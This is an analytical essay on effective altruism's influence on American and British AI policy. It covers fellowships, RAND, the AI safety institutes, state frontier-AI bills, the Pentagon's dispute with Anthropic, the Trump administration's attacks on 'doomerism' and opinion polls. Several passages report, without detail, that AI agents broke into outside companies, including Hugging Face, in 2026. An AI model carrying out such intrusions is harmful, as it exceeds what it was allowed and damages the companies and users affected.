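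Marc Andreessen described believers in AI risk as a cult in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, and his manifesto later that year listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, does not train frontier models, so the comparable evidence is how it spends and invests its money. Its spending on Leading the Future is consistent with his stated views, but its 2024 investment in Safe Superintelligence is less so. Sutskever founded that company after leaving OpenAI, and its name combines the movement's main fear with its main promise. The investment shows that the vocabulary of AI safety did not deter the firm from backing a company it expected to be valuable, but it doesn't show that Andreessen changed his mind about the danger.

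Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei says about AI. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he and Nadella were trying to develop a more positive message to counter public hostility to AI. Nadella published his warning about insiders the following month, so an executive can promote optimism in public and still want an off switch. Nvidia has a frontier safety framework, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, a large buyer of its chips.

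Nvidia has given up little to follow its framework so far, because its own models have generally been less capable than the leading ones. If its engineers found that one of its open-weight models could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to choose between following its framework and releasing a model that its customers wanted, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already had to do.

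## Advisers, institutes and state laws

A company can take safety advice from anyone, but people who advise a government can expect questions about who pays them. In late 2023, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published several articles on how much of the advice Washington received about AI came from people and organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

### Fellows in Congress

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks for up to two years. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead work on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.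 Other fellows worked for two important committees, at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI.

The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon did not hide it, and Bordelon found some of the placements on its website. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Bordelon's article for Fortune, nevertheless wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

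Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's fellows would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought a licensing system would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies and its fellows might help write laws that affected them. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic but promised to put any returns into his philanthropic work.

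Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that partly contradicted him. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

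The article showed where the fellows worked, but not what they changed. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Even if he was, a bill from that office wouldn't show that he inspired it, because a senator who already wants to regulate AI has more reason to take on an AI fellow.

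The Washington Examiner reported in November 2025, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped. Many Republicans who are hawkish on China want to restrict chip exports for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks may have introduced the bill without the fellow's influence.

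By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If each worked for a different member, they served fewer than 3% of the 535 members of Congress, though in 2023 Horizon fellows had worked for all three of Schumer's lead senators. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows.

The programme continued after the publicity. In 2026 Horizon ran a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). That summer it recruited fellows for 2027 and advertised a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

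### RAND and the security of AI models

RAND, one of America's oldest think tanks, has advised the government for decades. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny had worked in the Biden White House, and Politico called him a "luminary" among effective altruists. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

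In December Bordelon reported that RAND's staff had shaped parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. Matheny had told colleagues that RAND's analyses informed the order, so RAND's influence is well established. It is less clear whether the money bought that influence. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reports that some RAND employees worried the think tank had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND answered that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings and that giving policymakers research is its job.

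The technology site VentureBeat found the same network by accident. It had just published a story about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. After reading Politico's article, the reporter found that the five people who wrote RAND's report on protecting weights all had strong connections to effective altruism, and that Anthropic's head of information security ran a book club for effective altruists in his profession. Sella Nevo, one of the five, said this was unsurprising because the movement had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security. He added that the White House had obtained voluntary commitments on protecting weights months before RAND's report.

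In January 2024 VentureBeat interviewed people outside the effective altruism movement. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, did not consider language models an existential threat, but his company protected its model weights for business reasons. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived and that nobody had duped them. Since people who reject the movement's philosophy also want to guard model weights, ties to the movement are weak evidence about whether companies should do so. The ties are more relevant to which other dangers an adviser thinks deserve the government's attention.

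The suspicion had consequences for RAND. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee complained to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, that it was planning AI safety grants, possibly including one to RAND, without having announced a competitive process. Matheny's term on Anthropic's trust ended that month. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but Matheny was still running RAND that November.

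### Paul Christiano at the American institute

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, whose evaluations team had tested GPT-4. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. If the report is accurate, this is a clear source effect among government scientists. But it relied on at least two anonymous sources, and no named NIST employee confirmed it.

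Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he understood why scientists used to careful measurement might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. Another candidate would have faced the same unease, because it concerns the work itself.

In April 2024, the Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). No mass resignation over the appointment became public. The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, called the appointment part of an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists.

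Christiano nevertheless kept a post at the institute when Trump returned. In February 2025 its staff faced layoffs, but Fortune (2025) reported that most were vulnerable because they were new employees on probation. People running NIST's semiconductor programme were vulnerable for the same reason, so the threat of layoffs is poor evidence of hostility to effective altruism. The administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

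In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but removed him after four days. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. A department official said only that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His replacement, Chris Fall, left after about three months. Christiano stayed, although his ties to effective altruism were much better known than Burns's. Burns's connection to a company in conflict with the administration therefore seems to have mattered more than ties to effective altruism, although a director also attracts more political attention than an adviser.

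Christiano's network later limited his work in another way. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, while remaining a senior adviser at CAISI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed that he would take no part in CAISI's work on OpenAI or in any of CAISI's model evaluations. The recusal guards against a conflict of interest, but evaluating AI systems is CAISI's main work and Christiano is one of the country's most experienced evaluators, so the government loses some of the expertise it hired him for.

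### Britain's institute

The British government began a similar programme in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Several of its experts came from the same circles as the Americans. Christiano sat on its advisory board, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had helped found an Oxford research centre on AI governance that Open Philanthropy funded. But the board also included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A career civil servant became the institute's director.

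Politico's American article said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. A month earlier, its European edition had published a story on the influence of Silicon Valley "doomers". But the ties never became a major dispute between the parties. A Conservative government created the institute, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election, later changing "Safety" in its name to "Security".

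Labour had good reasons to do so. Its manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers would need people who could test those models. The institute placed little burden on companies because it had no power to block a release. The intelligence agencies had also been involved from the start. Britain had no equivalent of the American campaign against "doomers" for politicians to join. The contrast with the United States suggests that a network's ties matter much more once a political party makes an issue of them.

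### Four state bills

Most of the American advisers worked out of public view, but the state bills had named sponsors whom opponents could attack. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill by helping to write and promote it.

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that didn't meet these requirements. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode AI, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group.

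OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Some opponents portrayed the bill as an effective altruist project, pointing to Hendrycks's funding and to his stake in a start-up that tests AI systems, which he gave up that July. Others wrongly warned that developers could go to prison if someone misused their models. The criminal penalty was for lying to the state under oath, and Wiener removed it in August.

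Eight of California's Democrats in Congress also urged a veto, partly because they thought the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones. One of them, Ro Khanna, wrote to the Commerce Department two years later asking why CAISI lacked stable leadership. Khanna (2026) described Burns as a "respected AI researcher" whom the department had ousted. He evidently had no general objection to government work on AI safety or to officials from Anthropic.

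The legislature passed SB 1047 by about three to one in each chamber, so the campaign did not turn most lawmakers against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which didn't mention effective altruism, he argued that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public false confidence because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

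Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to weaken it. Illinois enacted the third law, SB 315, in July 2026.

| Bill | Main duties | Independent audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, ability to shut models down, reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
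| SB 53, California | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No | Signed, December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar to the other two laws | Yearly from 2028 | Signed, July 2026 |

### Why the later bills passed

The sponsors' ties can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. On SB 53, Hendrycks's group was replaced by the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had led FTX's charitable fund until the exchange collapsed. Newsom signed SB 53 despite this close connection to the scandal that had damaged effective altruism.

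The content changed much more. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duty of reasonable care, and mainly required large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework many had already promised to write. The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Hochul's agreement with lawmakers removed that ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

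Illinois's law helps narrow down which parts of SB 1047 made it hard to accept. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits were therefore acceptable in themselves, at least by 2026. The parts of SB 1047 that no later law revived are the legal duty to prevent a catastrophe and the requirement to be able to shut models down, which were also among the parts that most worried developers of open-weight models.

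Companies' positions changed as the content of the bills changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers comply through federal or European rules instead, a milder position than its opposition to SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups remained critical. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while calling for a national law. These reactions fit the view that companies care most about cost. But the companies were responding to weaker bills, so their reactions don't show whether they would have accepted SB 1047 under another sponsor.

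The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 does little to explain the states' decisions. It came long after California and New York had acted, and probably after Illinois legislators had voted, since their regular session normally ends in May. The expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 was more important. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its advice.

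That makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the later bill was milder and also had better-known academics behind it. Their support may have reassured Newsom as much as the changes did. But effective altruists were still among the sponsors, so if their involvement was enough to defeat SB 1047, its effect must have disappeared within a year or been outweighed by the new endorsements. Opponents of the RAISE Act did not rely much on the effective altruism label with voters either. When Leading the Future tried to keep Bores out of Congress, its best-known advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir.

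### Access and suspicion

The movement's critics in Washington disagreed about its advisers' aims. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued from the left that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had given about $97 million, had carefully directed Biden's 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China. The Federalist, from the right, accused the same donors of seeking unprecedented government control over AI. Both cited the movement's money and connections as evidence. This evidence shows that its advisers had access to officials, but not that they changed officials' decisions.

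Secrecy makes such accusations more convincing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's explanation, that the proposal wasn't final, is reasonable, but people who later learned of the email had some reason to wonder what else the network was circulating privately. California's legislators, by contrast, knew who had sponsored SB 1047 and could take that into account, and most of them voted for the bill.

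David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Disclosure would let an office discount a fellow's advice on matters where the fellow's funder has an interest, though it wouldn't give the office another expert to ask. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day have enough technical staff to make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary.

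As of October 2026, no member of the House appeared to have anyone in their personal office working only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Representative Nate Moran, a Republican active on AI safety, was about to recruit the first. An adviser on his payroll could make the same case as a Horizon fellow for testing a dangerous model, but opponents would have no outside donor to criticize.

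## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

The fight over state laws also led to the Trump administration's first public clash with Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill to regulate AI. Sacks, then the AI czar, wanted a single set of light national rules and soon accused Anthropic of frightening people into supporting stricter regulation.

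### From one company to a whole movement

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. He compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, but wrote that when we turn on the light we find real creatures, not clothes on a chair. The next day Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, complained of an effective altruist lobby and told safety organisations to talk to people who actually use and sell AI.

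A few days later Sacks added that Anthropic had consistently presented itself as a "foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. Amodei answered by listing the company's federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI action plan and the former Trump officials it had hired. He also quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had said AI would probably both help and hurt. The main policy disagreement was narrow. Both men said they preferred national rules, but Anthropic would not wait for Congress before supporting state laws.

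In November Sacks extended the accusation to the whole movement, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Fortune's Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt estimated that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and a few other donors had spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce that risk. The total therefore includes technical research as well as advocacy, and Sacks's phrase "propaganda money" describes only some of it.

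Sacks's other evidence was a survey, published in Stanford University's AI Index, in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, and American advocacy is unlikely to explain why the Dutch were more doubtful than Americans.

Matthew Adelstein, who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers billionaires talk about. A later Reuters/Ipsos poll partly supports him. In the poll, 84% of American voters considered AI a threat to workers, and 62% worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's Taiwanese report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Effective altruist money may have helped spread the fear of AI escaping control, even among people who have never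 heard of the movement. It is unlikely to have produced the more common fear about workers, which the movement's donors have seldom paid anyone to promote.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The next clash was over a contract worth up to $200 million, which the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic in July 2025. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. It argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves.

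Defense officials said they had no plans to do either, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to punish a company for refusing the terms.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms with links to foreign adversaries, and it could lose Anthropic its business with defence contractors. Nolan and Forlini quote Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic had used the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective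 altruism to "strong arm" the military into submission.

Neither of Anthropic's limits depends on effective altruism or longtermism. Civil liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for decades, and many Americans with no interest in philosophy share the company's concern about weapons. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025.

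Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the deal respected the same two limits. But OpenAI had accepted the wording about lawful purposes and was relying on existing law and technical safeguards to enforce the limits. Because the two companies had offered different terms, the OpenAI deal is weaker evidence that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic itself than it would be if the terms had been identical.

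Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic unable to get Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies while the two cases continued.

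Nine days after the appeals court's decision, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Claude Mythos and its ability to find software flaws. Curi and Caputo note that some in the administration had previously put aside their complaints about the company. Hegseth's remarks about effective altruism evidently did not stop his colleagues from talking to Anthropic when they needed something it had.

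### September 2026

Until September, effective altruism was a side issue in arguments about state laws and military contracts. It became a direct target within a week of 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his public warning. By 13 September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had joined Amodei in calling for slower AI development. AI agents had recently broken into several outside companies, including Hugging Face, and the executives wanted regulation to catch up.

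Trump answered on 14 September in a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, saying "The robots will not be taking over" and "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears of AI to his own impeachments and to "Russiagate", his name for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. He also wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

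An official Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Industry groups and their allies repeated the attack online.

The following week, a memo by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House began to circulate there. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy. The memo credits effective altruism with building an "AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It calls his sister's marriage to Holden Karnofsky and the family's other connections "the Anthropic knot". It also mentions Bankman-Fried and lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" among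 the movement's concerns, without tying any of these concerns to Amodei.

The memo mixes facts with distortions. Amodei did advise Open Philanthropy in its early years, but Ord and MacAskill founded the movement. The memo also says that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". Someone who counts everyone equally gives a foreigner the same weight as a citizen, not more. A person can also believe that shrimp suffer without preferring a shrimp to a child. Correcting the charge about foreigners would not satisfy Sankar and other national critics, though, because they object to equal weight itself.

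Four executives had asked for roughly the same slowdown, but Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of "doomerism". His ties to effective altruism may partly explain the choice, but he also differed from the other three in other ways. He had fought the Pentagon in court and backed state laws that the White House opposed. Officials also thought his company employed too many Biden-era liberals, and one told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. Anthropic would probably still have been in trouble with the administration if it had no history in effective altruism, although its critics would have had to use a different label.

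### The administration's own argument

The administration's case is mainly about China and economic growth. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, China may build the most powerful systems first and gain the military and economic advantages. The danger from AI would remain, because somebody would still have built those systems. If American companies were eight months ahead, a three-month pause would leave them five months ahead, but a year's pause would put them four months behind.

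Officials also worry that an AI slowdown would hurt the economy. A White House official said after the Reuters/Ipsos poll that the priority was a booming economy with more opportunities for workers. AI companies account for much of the recent growth in American share prices, so a sudden stop could hurt people with pensions as well as investors.

This argument is strong against a long pause that only Americans observe, but much weaker against accident reports or pre-release tests, which take little time. It also depends on whether China would join an agreement and whether inspectors could catch cheating, since a slowdown that bound both countries would roughly preserve the American lead. Trump also rejected an international slowdown.

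A president could believe that AI might escape human control and still think that losing to China would be worse. That argument does not depend on the danger being a hoax or on who first warned about AI. If officials had relied on it alone, they would have had no need to mention effective altruism.

Voters seem to take the argument about China seriously. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Support for safety is far higher when a question leaves out foreign competition. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even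 if that slowed development, and 9% did not. A standard is also a milder proposal than a slowdown, but the comparison suggests that the argument about China could greatly reduce support for a safety proposal, whoever wrote it.

### Whether the public changed its mind

A good test of the campaign's effect would compare answers to the same question before and after mid-September. Nolan and Forlini wrote that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited the Politico poll. But Politico published that poll on 16 September, two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, so most or all respondents probably answered before hearing much about the campaign.

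Quinnipiac's polls allow a better comparison, but only for the country as a whole. In late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The Hugging Face break-in and the first two weeks of the campaign both happened between the two polls. Either these events changed few people's answers to this question, or they changed them in opposite directions that roughly cancelled out.

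Public concern about AI was high after the attacks. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

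The longest series comes from YouGov, which divides people by ideology, not party. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals had gone from being 3 points less worried than conservatives to being 17 points more worried:

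change in the gap = change among liberals − change among conservatives = 19 − (−1) = 20 points

Nearly all of the change came from liberals, while conservatives were about as worried as they had been three years earlier. YouGov had published these results by 15 September, a day after Trump called the danger a hoax, so the September campaign cannot have caused most of the divide.

Other pollsters give figures by party, but for different questions. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a survey for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, does not name its pollster, so it deserves less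 weight. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters ran from 30 September to 5 October. An earlier YouGov survey, from March 2026 or before, asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying AI.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, by March | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI*, mid-September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
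| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos in 商傳媒, early October | 80% | 61% | 19 |

The rows show that Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to think the danger is urgent, but most people in both parties want the government to do something about it. Labow adds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans consider it highly important to keep AI under human control. The rows do not form a trend, because changing the question can make the gap between the parties look larger or smaller.

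The campaign did not turn most Republicans against AI rules. After two or three weeks of attacks, 61% of them wanted stricter regulation, and a third thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The campaign could still have had a smaller effect that these polls would miss. If 30% of Republicans heard the attacks and became 10 percentage points less likely to worry as a result, concern among all Republicans would fall by 3 points. If Republicans made up 30% of a sample like Labow's, the margin of error for their answers would be about 5 points, and more than 7 for a change between two such polls.

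### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

Concern about AI was not very partisan until recently. Republicans and Democrats rated its importance similarly in 2024. A study by Clearer Thinking, a group that researches reasoning and behaviour, published no later than April 2026, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. Even with other personal characteristics included, its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

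AI incidents could explain why liberals became more worried, but conservatives read about the same break-ins. Perhaps the incidents alarmed everyone and conservatives' loyalty to Trump cancelled the effect. Perhaps the incidents did little, and liberals grew more worried because Trump had allied himself with the AI industry. YouGov's figures cannot settle the matter. Call the effect of events on everyone *e*, and the effects of politics on liberals and conservatives *p* and *q*. Then

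e + p = 19 and e + q = −1

Concern rose 19 points among liberals and fell 1 point among conservatives, but these two changes are not enough to separate the effect of politics from the effect of events. If events raised concern by 10 points in both groups, politics added 9 points among liberals and removed 11 among conservatives. If events had no effect, politics accounted for the whole change in each group.

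The choice of messenger probably contributed. Engagious tested safety messages before the September attacks and found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. When the three men called for a slowdown in September, they probably appealed mainly to liberals who already believed them. Here too the source affected how people received the message, but they were reacting to rich technology executives, and few of them would have been thinking of effective altruism. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

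Age may explain a little of the party gap. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 are more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60. Younger Americans have also tended to vote Democratic.

Republicans may also not have noticed that their president had taken a side. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Of the rest, 42% weren't sure and 18% disapproved. While 42% thought he prioritized innovation, 28% thought he prioritized safety. People can't follow a party's position if they don't know what it is, so the gap could grow as more Republicans learn of Trump's views.

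Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. Labow found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The parties' supporters have begun to disagree about AI but are still unsure what their leaders think, whereas most voters know where the parties stand on climate change after decades of argument.

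### Congress, the White House and the midterms

The campaign's results may not show up in public opinion. Curi and Caputo say the memo's author wrote it with Trump in mind, and persuading the president could matter more than persuading many voters. Nolan and Forlini think the attacks were meant to discredit public anxiety before legislators could act on it.

By early October Congress had passed no law regulating AI, and observers expected none before the elections on 3 November. That suited the White House, but it is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because Congress had not passed such a law before the campaign either. The attacks did not silence Republicans who wanted federal action. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who remained an ally, called for it, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In the House, Jay Obernolte had a safety bill before the attacks, and a month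 after they began Nate Moran was recruiting a staff member to work only on AI.

Some Democrats are also hostile to effective altruism. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that its claims about AI safety were worthless. But Curi and Caputo also describe concern about AI safety as bipartisan. Politicians can apparently dislike the movement and still want some of the rules its members have proposed.

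Around the end of September, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced that several leading developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The principles are voluntary and the agreements set no consequences for a company that ignores them, so they are much weaker than the Illinois law. But effective altruists had spent several years promoting the idea of outside audits of AI companies and funding work on it, and Trump accepted a weak version while his officials were attacking the movement.

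Trump may have backed voluntary audits for several reasons. The break-ins had made it awkward to do nothing, voters in both parties wanted rules, and a voluntary agreement might persuade Congress that a law was unnecessary. The memo and the posts about "Americanism" did not keep audits off his agenda. They may have helped to keep the audits voluntary, but Trump had preferred light regulation long before he had any reason to think about effective altruism.

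The agreement did not make Trump's AI policy popular. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said they wanted new regulations and that his administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In the November poll described by EconoTimes, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved.

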